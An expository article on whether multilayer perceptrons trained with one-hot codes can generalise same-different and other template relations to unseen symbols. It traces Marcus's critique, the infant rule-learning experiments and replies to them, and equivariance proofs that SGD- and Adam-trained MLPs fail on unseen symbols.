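# Can multilayer perceptrons learn relations that carry over to symbols they never saw in training?

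## Background: MLPs, symbols and relational tasks

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), or fully-connected network, is the most basic kind of neural network. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to them. With enough units, an MLP can fit almost any set of examples. It is less clear whether it can learn a relation, such as "these two things are the same", that carries over to things absent from its training. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 1998 that it cannot, and researchers have disputed this ever since.

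*Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) illustrates the problem with two-letter words. Someone learns that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones, and is then asked about YY and YZ. Most people will say at once that YY is good and YZ is bad, although neither Y nor Z occurred in any example. This is a thought experiment. Tupper and Shahriari (2016), who used an earlier version in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, did not know whether anyone had run it in exactly that form, but they cite similar experiments in which people extended identity rules to new speech sounds. The question here is what scores an MLP will give YY and YZ after training on the same eight words.

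Sameness is a standard test case for abstract relations because it applies to any objects. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) lists studies of it in honeybees, pigeons, crows, parrots and infants, with little agreement on which animals grasp the relation and which rely on perceptual shortcuts. Language also depends on sameness. English speakers say "salad salad" to mean the usual lettuce kind, and listeners must notice that the two words are the same to understand the phrase.

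### How an MLP works and how it trains

An MLP turns a list of numbers x into an output f(x). With one hidden layer the formula is

h = φ(W₁x + b₁)

f(x) = w·h + b₂

Each hidden unit multiplies each entry of x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through φ. Each row of the matrix W₁ holds one unit's weights. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, φ(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. Deeper MLPs repeat the first line several times, with new weights for each layer. The symbol θ stands for all the weights and biases.

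A loss function measures how wrong the output f(x) is on an example x with correct label y. The squared loss is (f(x) − y)². For yes-or-no tasks, many people prefer the cross-entropy loss, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) is the output converted into a probability, and y is 1 for a good word and 0 for a bad one.

Training starts from random weights, typically independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and lowers the loss in many small steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one example or a small batch at each step t and computes the gradient gₜ, the list of rates at which the loss on that batch rises as each weight rises. It then moves every weight a little way downhill:

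θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ

where η is the step size. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed a method that in effect gives each weight its own step size, and *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts it among the most common adaptive methods in deep learning. Adam keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

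Both averages start at 0, which drags the early values towards 0, so Adam corrects them before it takes the step:

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

All of these operations work on each weight separately. Kingma and Ba suggest η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Dividing by √v̂ₜ makes the step nearly independent of the gradient's size. On the first step, m̂₁ = g₁ and v̂₁ = g₁², so every weight whose gradient is much larger than ε in magnitude moves by about η in the direction opposite to its gradient. A weight whose gradient is 0 at every step never moves under Adam or SGD.

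### One-hot codes and slots

An MLP takes numbers as input, so someone has to choose how to encode letters as numbers. The one-hot (or localist) code gives each of the 26 letters a list of 26 entries, with a 1 in the place reserved for that letter and 0 everywhere else. Brugiapaglia and colleagues encode a two-letter word by joining its two lists end to end into one list of 52 entries. CC then has 1s in places 3 and 29, CD in places 3 and 30, and YZ in places 25 and 52.

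Because all the other entries are 0, the sum inside a hidden unit has only three terms:

u(first letter) + v(second letter) + bias

Here u(C) is the unit's weight on the input for "C in slot 1", and v(C) is its weight on a separate input for "C in slot 2". Nothing in the input or the random starting weights links place 3 to place 29, so only the person who chose the code knows that both stand for C.

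Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, point out two consequences. One-hot codes are all equally far apart, so no letter resembles any other. And if an input entry is 0 in every training example, the weights attached to it keep their initial values, because the gradient for a first-layer weight contains the input entry as a factor. (Some training set-ups add weight decay, which pulls all weights towards 0, but that adds no information about the missing letter.)

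Symbols can also have distributed codes, in which several entries are active for each symbol, so the codes of different symbols can overlap. A shared embedding is a single matrix that maps a symbol to the same vector in every slot. Geiger and colleagues attribute the length of the dispute partly to the narrow range of codes in the early experiments.

### Template tasks

The puzzle belongs to a family of tasks that *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi et al., 2024) defines precisely and calls template tasks. A template is a string of fixed length in which each entry is either an ordinary symbol or a wildcard, written as a Greek letter. A substitution map assigns a symbol to each wildcard and is injective, so different wildcards receive different symbols. A string matches a template if some substitution map turns the template into the string without assigning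 any wildcard a symbol already in the template. For example, QQRST matches the template ααβST. QQQST does not match, because α and β would both have to be Q, and neither does QQSST, because β would have to be S.

Every template z in the task has a label f\*(z). To make a training example, one draws a template at random, fills in its wildcards with a random substitution map, and attaches the template's label, perhaps with some noise, so the label itself depends only on the template.

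The same-different task has two templates, αα with label +1 and αβ with label −1. Substitutions must be injective, so α and β always become different symbols. Otherwise, both could become A, and the string AA would match both templates and have two labels. The training data might consist of AA and BB with label +1 and AB and BA with label −1. A network that has learned the relation should give +1 to CC and −1 to CD.

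Boix-Adserà and colleagues also say exactly what success means. Write f̂ for the trained network. It generalises on unseen symbols with error (ε, δ) if, for every string x that matches a template z of the task,

(f̂(x) − f\*(z))² ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ

where the probability is over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights and the choice of examples. The condition covers every matching string, so a network that regularly gets CD wrong fails it however well it does on A and B. Plenty of practical tasks have this form. What a short program prints, for instance, does not depend on the names its author gave the variables.

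### Three tests of generalisation

A claim that a network "generalises" can refer to tests of very different difficulty.

The mildest is a test on unseen examples. Twenty-six letters make 676 two-letter words, 26 of them same and 650 different. An experimenter trains on a random part of these and tests on the rest. Every letter will probably have turned up in training, often in both slots. (The two classes need balancing, since a network that always answered "different" would be right on 96% of the words.)

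A stricter test uses new combinations of symbols seen in training. For example, K might occur in training in KA and BK, but never in KK. MLPs can fail this test too. In *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, Kopparti and Weyde (2019) trained MLPs to say whether two binary vectors of length 10 were equal. Every vector in the test set also occurred in the training set, in unequal pairs. Test accuracy was 50% when each vector had appeared in one slot and 52% when it had appeared in both, where chance was 50%. The set-up may have put the networks at a disadvantage, because the only training pairs certain to contain those vectors were labelled "unequal".

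Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, got a much better result on a task that looks harder. Their MLP saw an example of a pattern and had to complete a second sequence in the same pattern. After PQP RS the answer is R, and after PQQ RS it is S. In the most extreme version of training, half the vocabulary appeared only in the role of P and half only in the role of Q, and the test reversed the roles. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the MLP's accuracy on the reversed test was perfect. With 100 tokens, accuracy fell as the share of single-role tokens rose. The tokens reached this MLP through a shared embedding, and all of them had appeared in training, so the result concerns new combinations of familiar tokens and doesn't show how the MLP would handle a token it had never seen.

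In a test of unseen symbols, no test symbol occurs in any training example. The puzzle about YY and YZ is one such test. Geiger and colleagues insist on entirely separate vocabularies for training and testing, because any overlap could let a network score well by memorising parts of the training set. A system can do well with new combinations of familiar symbols and still be unable to attempt this test. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) makes this criticism of a network by Lake and Baroni, which learned to interpret familiar words in new arrangements. The network's vocabulary is a small fixed set of invented words and colours, and after training it has no representation for any other word and no means of acquiring one.

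### What an MLP can represent and what training finds

An MLP might fail that test because no weights solve the task, or because training doesn't find weights that do. A small construction shows that solutions exist for one-hot codes.

Number the symbols from 1 to m, and let the input be symbol i in slot 1 and symbol j in slot 2. Give one hidden unit the weight i for "symbol i in slot 1" and the weight −j for "symbol j in slot 2", for every i and j, so that its sum is i − j. Give another hidden unit the same weights with the signs reversed, so that its sum is j − i. After the ReLU at most one of the two is above 0, and together they add up to |i − j|. An output layer with weights −1 and −1 and a bias of 1 gives

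f = 1 − max(0, i − j) − max(0, j − i) = 1 − |i − j|

| Word | i, j | Unit for i − j | Unit for j − i | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CD | 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| YY | 25, 25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| YZ | 25, 26 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ZA | 26, 1 | 25 | 0 | −24 |

The output is 1 for identical symbols and at most 0 for different ones, so a threshold of ½ correctly classifies every pair of symbols in the alphabet. If the labels have to be exactly +1 and −1, one more ReLU can turn every negative output into 0. Doubling the result and subtracting 1 then gives +1 for identical symbols and −1 for different ones.

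Geiger and colleagues wrote down similar weights for symbols coded as vectors of n real numbers, using 2n hidden units to compute the absolute differences between the two vectors entry by entry. They also proved that no such network can classify all pairs of real vectors correctly. Its outputs vary continuously, so if it classifies x as the same as x, it must also classify x as the same as some slightly different vector. A finite alphabet avoids this problem because i and j differ by at least 1 whenever the symbols differ. Tong and Pehlevan used four hidden units for symbols drawn as random vectors. Their network classifies identical pairs correctly and, with suitable output weights, classifies different pairs correctly with a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

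So the difficulty must lie in training, as Kopparti and Weyde concluded from the general fact that MLPs can approximate any reasonable function. When they split their pairs of binary vectors at random, MLPs with one hidden layer reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and 48–55% on the test pairs.

With one-hot codes, the construction needs a weight of 25 for "Y in slot 1" and −25 for "Y in slot 2" in one unit, and the reverse in the other. Training on examples without a Y leaves all four weights at their random starting values. Other solutions exist, but they all need suitable weights for Y.

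Tupper and Shahriari tested this by training MLPs with one to three hidden layers on the 24 words AA to XX, with a target score of 1, and on 48 mismatched words from the same 24 letters, with a target of 0. Averaged over 40 runs with one-hot codes, AA scored close to 1. In the networks with one hidden layer, YY and ZZ scored about 0.3, roughly the share of matching words in the training set (24 out of 72), and the networks could not distinguish them from YZ and ZY. More layers did not help. These networks were trained with L-BFGS, another gradient-based method, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about SGD and Adam. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that with concatenated one-hot codes, neither SGD nor Adam finds weights that work for unseen symbols, whatever the amount of training data.

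## Marcus's criticism and the replies to it

Marcus's criticism grew out of a wider dispute over connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with trained networks of simple units. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They thought connectionist networks gave no reason to expect this. Their example rearranges familiar words, whereas Marcus asked what happens with a word the learner has never met.

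In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) directed his argument at models meant to do without mental symbols and rules. He did not object to networks built to manipulate symbols, and hoped to see more of them.

Marcus's argument starts from the premise that people can apply what they know to new words. People who are told "if glork then frum" and then "glork" infer "frum". Someone who hears the name Dweezil as the subject of one sentence can use it as the object of the next. Much of the evidence consists of everyday examples like these, but Marcus also cited an experiment by Tomasello and Olguin in which children under 23 months used a nonsense noun in a new grammatical role.

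The next premise describes the models, by which Marcus meant MLPs and simple recurrent networks. A simple recurrent network is an MLP with an extra layer that stores the previous hidden values, so that it can take in words one at a time. Both learn by backpropagation, which computes the gradient layer by layer, starting from the output.

To match people, Marcus continued, these models would have to generalise outside their "training space". If inputs are lists of features that are either on or off, an input lies outside this space when at least one feature has a value it never had in training. A new combination of values that all occurred in training is still inside. Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network, for example, learned 100 of 104 facts about who was related to whom in two families, then got three of the other four right in one run and all four in another. But each person had a separate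 input unit, so a new family member would switch on a unit that had been off throughout training.

Marcus's last premise is that the models cannot generalise outside the training space. He concluded that they cannot explain how people extend relations to arbitrary new things. His claim is about what the models can learn, and he accepted that some set of weights could represent each function he discussed, just as hand-picked weights solve the same-different task for a whole alphabet.

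### Copying even numbers

Marcus's main demonstration is a task of copying binary numbers, so the input 01100 should give 01100. All the training numbers are even, so their last digit is always 0. The test is on odd numbers, such as 11111. When Marcus tried this informally on adults, they consistently answered 11111.

The networks had ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. When Marcus trained one on all 1,024 ten-digit binary numbers, it learned to copy them all. When he trained one on the even numbers only, it copied the first nine digits of an odd number and put a 0 at the end. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference. Marcus didn't call the network's answer a mistake. Every training output ended in 0, so always ending in 0 fits the examples as well as copying does, although people choose copying.

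Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, repeated the experiment with five-digit numbers and a fully connected network without hidden units. They trained it on the 16 even numbers for 1,000 passes and averaged the results over 100 random starts. Accuracy was 100% on the even numbers and 12% on the odd ones. The 12% is probably luck, because on an odd number the last input unit adds its random starting weights to the outputs, and these occasionally push the last output over the threshold without making the others wrong.

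### Why the weights do not move

Marcus explained the failure from the equations of backpropagation. Take a hidden unit k and write aₖ for its total before the nonlinear function φ:

aₖ = Wₖ₁x₁ + Wₖ₂x₂ + … + bₖ

The weight Wₖᵢ can affect the loss L only through aₖ, and raising Wₖᵢ by a small amount raises aₖ by xᵢ times that amount. By the chain rule, the gradient is

∂L/∂Wₖᵢ = δₖ xᵢ, where δₖ = ∂L/∂aₖ

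The factor δₖ is the error signal, which depends on the label and all the other weights and may be large. But if xᵢ is 0 in every training example, the product δₖxᵢ is always 0, and so is its average over any batch. SGD therefore never changes the weight.

Marcus derived this for plain backpropagation and added that most variants share the limitation. Adam has the same limitation, even though it can greatly enlarge small gradients. If a weight's gradient is 0 at every step, both of Adam's running averages stay at 0, so the weight moves by η · 0 / (√0 + ε) = 0, where the small constant ε prevents division of 0 by 0.

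Weight decay does move these weights. In its simplest form it multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ sets the strength of the decay, so that after t steps

Wₖᵢ(t) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ Wₖᵢ(0)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, a weight falls to about 37% of its starting value in 100,000 steps. Some programs instead add the decay to the gradient before Adam processes it. Adam then largely cancels the effect of λ's size, and the weight at first moves toward 0 by about η per step. In both versions, the weight's path depends only on its starting value and the training settings, not on any label or example.

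Marcus named this property input independence. He paired it with output independence, which concerns the weights from the hidden units to the outputs. For an output unit j with value oⱼ and target tⱼ, backpropagation changes the weight from hidden unit a by

η (tⱼ − oⱼ) oⱼ (1 − oⱼ) hₐ

where hₐ is the value of the hidden unit and the output function is the S-shaped logistic curve. The targets of the other outputs don't appear in the formula. In the copying task, the last output has the target 0 in every example, so it learns to stay near 0, and nothing it receives reflects the fact that the other nine outputs are learning to copy. The outputs do influence one another indirectly, because they share hidden units, but each still has to learn separately what to do with the hidden values. Marcus's name for the two properties together is training independence.

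A further experiment tested whether the network only needed some experience with the last unit. Marcus first trained a network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, and then trained it on even numbers to reverse the digits, so that 11000 becomes 00011. The weights from the last input had changed in the first stage, yet the network did not extend reversal to odd numbers. During the second stage, those weights again received a gradient of 0, and the target for the first output, where the last digit should now go, was always 0. Experience with a unit in one task therefore didn't help in another. By contrast, people who reverse W X H into H X W can go on to reverse S O C, or even a row of unfamiliar squiggles.

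In the same-different task, input independence applies in full when the letters have one-hot codes. Output independence is irrelevant because an MLP that judges pairs has a single output.

In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) described an exception to his criticism. If a single input unit carries the whole number as its value and connects to a single output unit with a weight of 1, the network copies any number. It can learn to do this from very few examples. It can only learn functions of the form f(x) = mx + b, which apply to all inputs alike, so it could never learn an arbitrary mapping such as a telephone directory. Marcus regarded such a unit as a variable and the connection as a copying operation, so he considered the network an implementation of symbol manipulation. His criticism therefore applies to networks that spread each variable over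 several units, as one-hot codes do.

### The experiment with seven-month-olds

In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues published an experiment that moved the dispute to infants. Seven-month-olds listened to three-syllable "sentences" for two minutes. Some infants heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". The researchers measured how long each infant looked towards a light flashing beside the loudspeaker.

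Of the 16 infants, 15 looked longer when the sentence broke the familiar pattern. Looking times differed by about 40% on average. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the effect size as 1.13 (Hedges' g, roughly the difference in standard deviations), which is very large for infant research. However, the consonants in the first set of sentences also followed a voiced-unvoiced-voiced pattern that infants might have picked up instead. A second experiment removed this flaw, and again 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern (g = 0.76). A third compared AAB with ABB, so that infants could not succeed by noticing whether a syllable was repeated immediately. All 16 looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern (g = 1.19).

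Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants store the three syllables in variables X, Y and Z and learn a rule such as "X equals Z". They also trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next syllable, and it failed on new syllables. Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, object that the rule account is itself incomplete, because it describes what the infants end up with but not how they get from the sounds to the rule.

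The infant result now looks much weaker than it did in 1999. An earlier meta-analysis of 91 studies found an average effect of 0.25. Visser and colleagues later tried to replicate the result in 30 laboratories, using new stimuli and infants aged 5 to 12 months. They tested 839 infants, analysed data from 650, and found no significant difference between familiar and unfamiliar patterns. Their Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence that there was no effect, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning when analysed separately. Age, experimental method and growing up with more than one language made no significant difference. The study removes the best reason for thinking that the ability is robust in the first year of life, but because it was a conceptual replication, not an exact one, it does not prove that the original infants learned nothing.

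Marcus's argument against the networks still holds despite this, because it doesn't depend on the infant results. Adults extend patterns to new symbols, and the gradient for the weights from an unused input is 0. The infant study mattered mostly because it prompted other researchers to build networks that could pass its test.

### The networks offered in reply

At least nine models appeared in less than a year, and most distinguished the two patterns on new syllables. Researchers disagreed about what made those models succeed.

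Seidenberg and Elman gave a simple recurrent network prior training. They represented each syllable by 12 phonetic features, so a new syllable shared features with old ones, and they trained the network with a signal indicating whether a syllable matched the one before. Marcus replied that whatever supplied this signal was already applying the rule "if x = y, output 1, otherwise 0", and that a nearly identical network without it had failed. This is a reasonable objection about infants, since nobody tells them which syllables match, but a weaker one about what networks can learn. All training data for the same-different task include such labels, and Tupper and Shahriari's one-hot networks still could not separate YY from YZ when trained with them. Labels alone therefore can't account for Seidenberg and Elman's success, and the overlapping features probably explain much of it.

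Altmann and Dienes (1999) used one-hot codes, which do not overlap, and added a second hidden layer to the network. After training it on the first set of sentences, they froze the weights between the two hidden layers. The network kept learning during the test, and it learned new sentences faster when they followed the old pattern, because it could map each new syllable onto hidden activity that the frozen weights already handled. Like the original network, it could not continue a new sentence correctly on the first attempt. By the time it succeeded, the new syllables had become training examples, so this was not strictly a test of unseen symbols.

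Marcus also doubted that the network had learned the pattern at all. After he let it map "wo fe wo" onto "ga ti ga", it treated "fe wo wo" as more familiar than "fe wo fe", apparently because it had learned that "wo" comes last. He and Shoba Bandi Rao reported that infants showed the opposite preference, although the large replication is a reason to be careful with that result too.

Michiro Negishi kept the simple recurrent network but encoded each syllable as a pair of real numbers, one for the position of the vowel and one for the place in the mouth where the consonant is formed. The network then made larger prediction errors on sentences that broke the pattern. Thomas Shultz used just three input units, one for each position in the sentence, and gave each syllable as a single number (1 for "ga", 3 for "li", 7 for "ni"). His network learned to reproduce its input, and it reproduced new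 sentences more accurately when they followed the familiar pattern.

Marcus gave both the same answer, that a unit that can hold any syllable as a number is a variable, so these networks implement what they were supposed to replace. Alhama and Zuidema find this unconvincing for Negishi's network, where the signal passes through nonlinear hidden units and mixes with the network's memory, so it can't simply be copied from input to output. Whether to call such a unit a variable is a question of definition. The number codes matter for MLPs because they put new syllables on the same scale as old ones, so a new syllable, unlike one in a one-hot code, uses weights that training has already adjusted.

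Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin used a network that learned to find the boundaries between syllables from 11 phonological features, stress and pauses. It found boundaries better in sentences with the unfamiliar pattern, and they suggested that this is why infants look longer. Marcus had the stronger argument here. The pauses between syllables were 250 milliseconds long in both parts of the experiment, so infants had no reason to notice boundaries in one part and miss them in the other. Christiansen and Curtin also reported no statistical test of the difference.

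Other designers built the comparison into their networks. Michael Gasser and Eliana Colunga used units that respond to whether two syllables are the same, whichever syllables they are. Lokendra Shastri and Soowon Chang represented ABA with a unit that makes the first and third positions fire in the same rhythm. Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus's test is the most informative because it compared two versions of one network. Only the version that could store earlier syllables and compare them with the current one reproduced the infants' behaviour. These results support Marcus's view that something has to compare the syllables, but they don't show that training can produce the comparison, because the designers supplied it.

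Marcus had anticipated the suggestion that distributed codes would solve the problem, and he had two objections. The first is that new items often contain new features, so the problem remains. The second is that overlapping codes become ambiguous when a network has to give several answers at once. If units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike, then an output with all four units on could mean Arthur and Victoria or Penny and Mike. This ambiguity is a problem for a network that lists Penny's children or predicts every possible next word, but not for one that answers "same" or "different", so only the first objection applies to the question about pairs. Whether that objection holds depends on the code, and some overlapping codes let an MLP classify unseen symbols better than chance.

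### What "outside the training space" left open

Marcus's 1998 definition of the training space is clear once the features are fixed, but whether an item falls inside that space depends on how the symbols are coded. In the earlier example of two-letter words, where training uses the letters A to X, YY is outside the training space under a one-hot code because no example has a 1 in the place for Y. With the same relation and training words, YY is inside if the letters are numbered from 0 to 25 and each number is written with five binary digits, because the letters A to X (0 to 23) already include both a 0 and a 1 in every position. In the later book chapter, Marcus described the training space more loosely, as the part of the input space where the training examples cluster.

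Even with a fixed code, whether an input lies inside or outside the training space does not determine whether a network will generalise to it. Marcus claimed only that networks sometimes, but not always, generalise to inputs inside the space. Mitchell and Bowers found a counterexample for inputs outside it. They trained a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, on even numbers, and it copied all the odd ones correctly. Because the weights were shared, what the network learned from the other digits also applied to the last one. According to Mitchell and Bowers, both sides had wrongly assumed that a network needs overlapping activity to generalise. The connectionists James McClelland and David Plaut had also held this view, though they thought the overlap could arise inside the network and need not be present in the input. Training independence therefore applies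 to networks with separate weights for each input, such as ordinary MLPs, not to neural networks in general.

The same-different task also fell outside the cases Marcus was most confident about. He built his argument around functions that hold for every input and give each input its own output, such as copying or adding "-ing" to a verb. A same-different judgement gives all matching pairs one answer and all other pairs another. Marcus left open the case of functions whose inputs share outputs, because it is harder to tell what mechanism produces them. In 1998 Jeffrey Elman replied with a network that generalised a function of this type. Marcus answered that the example was irrelevant to his argument and that Elman had stayed inside the training space.

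The derivation proves that training does not change the weights for an unseen symbol, but its largest gap was that it did not establish how those weights affect the network's answers. They are still random numbers, and the signal they send passes through other weights that training has changed. Someone still had to show that this signal can't help the network tell YY from YZ. Marcus also extended input independence to inputs that vary but predict nothing about the output, and he himself called this extension an unproven corollary that appeared to be true. In *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020) took up his claim for a single identity rule and replaced the training space with a condition they could check: whether swapping two unseen letters changes anything in the training data or in the way the network learns.

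## The proof that MLPs fail on unseen symbols

A symmetry argument closes the gap in Marcus's derivation. Tupper and Shahriari stated it for learning algorithms in general, with a two-line proof.

They treat a learning algorithm as a function L(D, w), the score that a model trained on the data D gives to the word w. A symmetry σ is a one-to-one map of the set of words onto itself, such as reversing the letters of every word. Applying σ to a data set changes the words but keeps their ratings. The theorem has one condition on the data and one on the algorithm:

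σ(D) = D

L(σ(D), σ(w)) = L(D, w) for every D and w

The data condition holds if the transformed data set contains exactly the same rated words as the original. The algorithm condition holds if transforming every word, in training and in the test, leaves the score unchanged. Together they give

L(D, w) = L(σ(D), σ(w)) = L(D, σ(w))

so the algorithm gives w and σ(w) the same score.

Tupper and Shahriari illustrate this with an invented language in which a two-letter word is good if its second letter is at least as sonorous (roughly, as close to a vowel) as its first. For example, BA is good and AB is bad. Suppose every training word has two equally sonorous letters, and its reverse is also in the data. Reversing every word leaves the data unchanged, so an algorithm that treats both orders alike must give AB and BA the same score. The algorithm isn't necessarily at fault, because the examples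 don't show which order is right.

For the same-different task, the proof uses a symmetry σ that swaps Y and Z in slot 2 and leaves slot 1 alone. If no training word has Y or Z in slot 2, σ leaves the training data unchanged but turns YY into YZ. Any algorithm that satisfies the algorithm condition for σ therefore gives YY and YZ the same score, although YY is good and YZ is bad. The swap must be limited to one slot because swapping Y and Z in both would turn YY into ZZ, and even a learner that had mastered the relation would score those two alike.

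An MLP starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data give different scores. Tupper and Shahriari therefore replaced each score with its average over runs, and the same two-line proof then shows that w and σ(w) have equal average scores. They relied on experiments to show that MLPs behave this way. Brugiapaglia and colleagues later proved the algorithm condition for networks trained with SGD and Adam.

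### Why training an MLP is equivariant

When the starting weights are random, the algorithm condition becomes that training must be equivariant. This means that applying the same transformation to all training and test inputs doesn't change the distribution of the trained network's answers.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, set out what a network needs for this. Write W for the first weight matrix and ψ for all the other weights and biases. The network must have the form

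f(x) = g(Wx; ψ)

so that the input affects the output only through the product Wx. The entries of W must start as independent draws from a single distribution, and they must be independent of ψ. An ordinary MLP meets both requirements.

Let P be a permutation matrix, so that Px has the same entries as x in a different order. The transpose Pᵀ puts them back, which means that PᵀP is the identity matrix. The matrix WPᵀ has the same columns as W, rearranged to match the new order of the inputs, and

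(WPᵀ)(Px) = W(PᵀP)x = Wx

If two networks share the same ψ, the one with first matrix WPᵀ therefore gives Px the same output that the one with first matrix W gives x.

The proof compares two training runs. The original run starts from W₀ and ψ₀ and trains on examples (x, y). The shuffled run starts from W₀Pᵀ and ψ₀ and trains on the examples (Px, y), taken in the same order. The claim is that whenever the original run has reached the weights W and ψ, the shuffled run has reached WPᵀ and ψ.

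This is true at the start. Suppose it is true at some later step. Both networks compute the same Wx, so they have the same output, the same loss and the same error signals. Collect the error signals δₖ of the first-layer units in a column δ. In the original run, the gradient for the first matrix is δxᵀ, which is the formula δₖxᵢ written for all weights at once. In the shuffled run it is

δ(Px)ᵀ = δxᵀPᵀ

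An SGD step of size η then takes the shuffled run's first matrix to

WPᵀ − ηδxᵀPᵀ = (W − ηδxᵀ)Pᵀ

which is the original run's new matrix with its columns rearranged. The gradient for ψ depends only on Wx, ψ and y, so ψ changes in the same way in both runs. The claim therefore still holds after the step, and by induction it holds after every step.

So the shuffled run ends with a network that gives Px the same output that the original network gives x. The entries of W₀ are independent and identically distributed, so rearranging its columns doesn't change its distribution, and W₀Pᵀ has the same distribution as W₀. The shuffled run therefore has the same distribution as a training run on the shuffled data that starts from W₀, which proves equivariance.

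Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved a general version that holds under three conditions. Some change to the weights must cancel the change to the inputs, every update must preserve this cancellation, and the change to the weights must leave the distribution of initial weights unchanged. They describe these conditions as "natural and almost necessary".

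Brugiapaglia and colleagues first gave a shorter proof that does not follow the training updates. It applies to a learner that finds the unique minimum of its loss, but they thought a unique minimum unlikely in practice. Without a penalty on large weights, the cross-entropy loss may have no minimum at all, because ever larger weights can keep lowering it. The step-by-step proof avoids this problem because it holds wherever training stops.

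Abbe and Boix-Adserà warn against confusing equivariant training with an equivariant network. The symmetry is in the distribution over training runs, but a single trained MLP will usually change its output if someone shuffles its inputs.

### The four-symbol example

Suppose the alphabet has four symbols, A to D, and the training set contains only AA and BB, labeled +1, and AB and BA, labeled −1. With one-hot codes, the input has eight coordinates. Coordinates 1 to 4 stand for A to D in slot 1, and coordinates 5 to 8 stand for A to D in slot 2. Let P be the permutation that swaps only coordinates 7 and 8, which stand for C and D in slot 2.

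| Word | Used in | Coordinates equal to 1 | After the swap | Word after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | training | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | AA |
| BB | training | 2, 6 | 2, 6 | BB |
| AB | training | 1, 6 | 1, 6 | AB |
| BA | training | 2, 5 | 2, 5 | BA |
| CC | test | 3, 7 | 3, 8 | CD |
| CD | test | 3, 8 | 3, 7 | CC |

The swap changes no training input, so training on the swapped data is the same as training on the original data. By equivariance, the trained network's output for CC has the same distribution as its output for CD. The same argument with coordinates 3 and 4 also swapped extends this to DC and DD, so the outputs for all four words made of unseen letters have the same distribution.

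The weights show why. Write w₁ to w₈ for the columns of W and b for the biases of the first layer. The totals that enter the first layer's nonlinear function are

w₃ + w₇ + b for CC

w₃ + w₈ + b for CD

Coordinates 7 and 8 are 0 in every training example, so the gradient never changes w₇ or w₈, and these columns never influence any other weight. After training, w₇ and w₈ are still two independent draws from one distribution, regardless of the other weights. However well the later layers are trained, there is nothing in the network to distinguish w₇ as the column that belongs with w₃. Marcus's derivation omits this step.

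The network also scores CC above CD in at most half of all runs, because exchanging w₇ and w₈ reverses the ranking and the exchanged weights are equally likely. It classifies both words correctly in at most a quarter of runs, whatever threshold separates "same" from "different". With all the other weights fixed, let q be the probability that a random draw of the last column puts the output above the threshold. Both words are classified correctly only if the draw for CC puts the output above the threshold and the independent draw for CD does not. The probability of this is q(1 − q), which is at most ¼.

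Suppose one run gives CC a score of 0.3 and CD a score of −0.2, so both signs are right. An equally likely run, identical except that w₇ and w₈ are exchanged, gives CC −0.2 and CD 0.3, so both signs are wrong.

### The theorem for template tasks

Boix-Adserà and colleagues extended the argument from pairs to template tasks. Each string has k symbols from an alphabet of m, so its concatenated one-hot codes form an input of km entries. The MLP can have any number of layers, and all its weights start as independent Gaussian draws. SGD minimises the squared loss on a fresh example at each step, with any sequence of step sizes. A symbol is unseen if the training distribution never produces it.

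Their Lemma I.7 concerns two strings x₁ and x₂ that consist entirely of unseen symbols. After any number t of training steps,

E[f(x₁; θₜ)] = E[f(x₂; θₜ)]

where E is the average over the starting weights and the random choice of examples.

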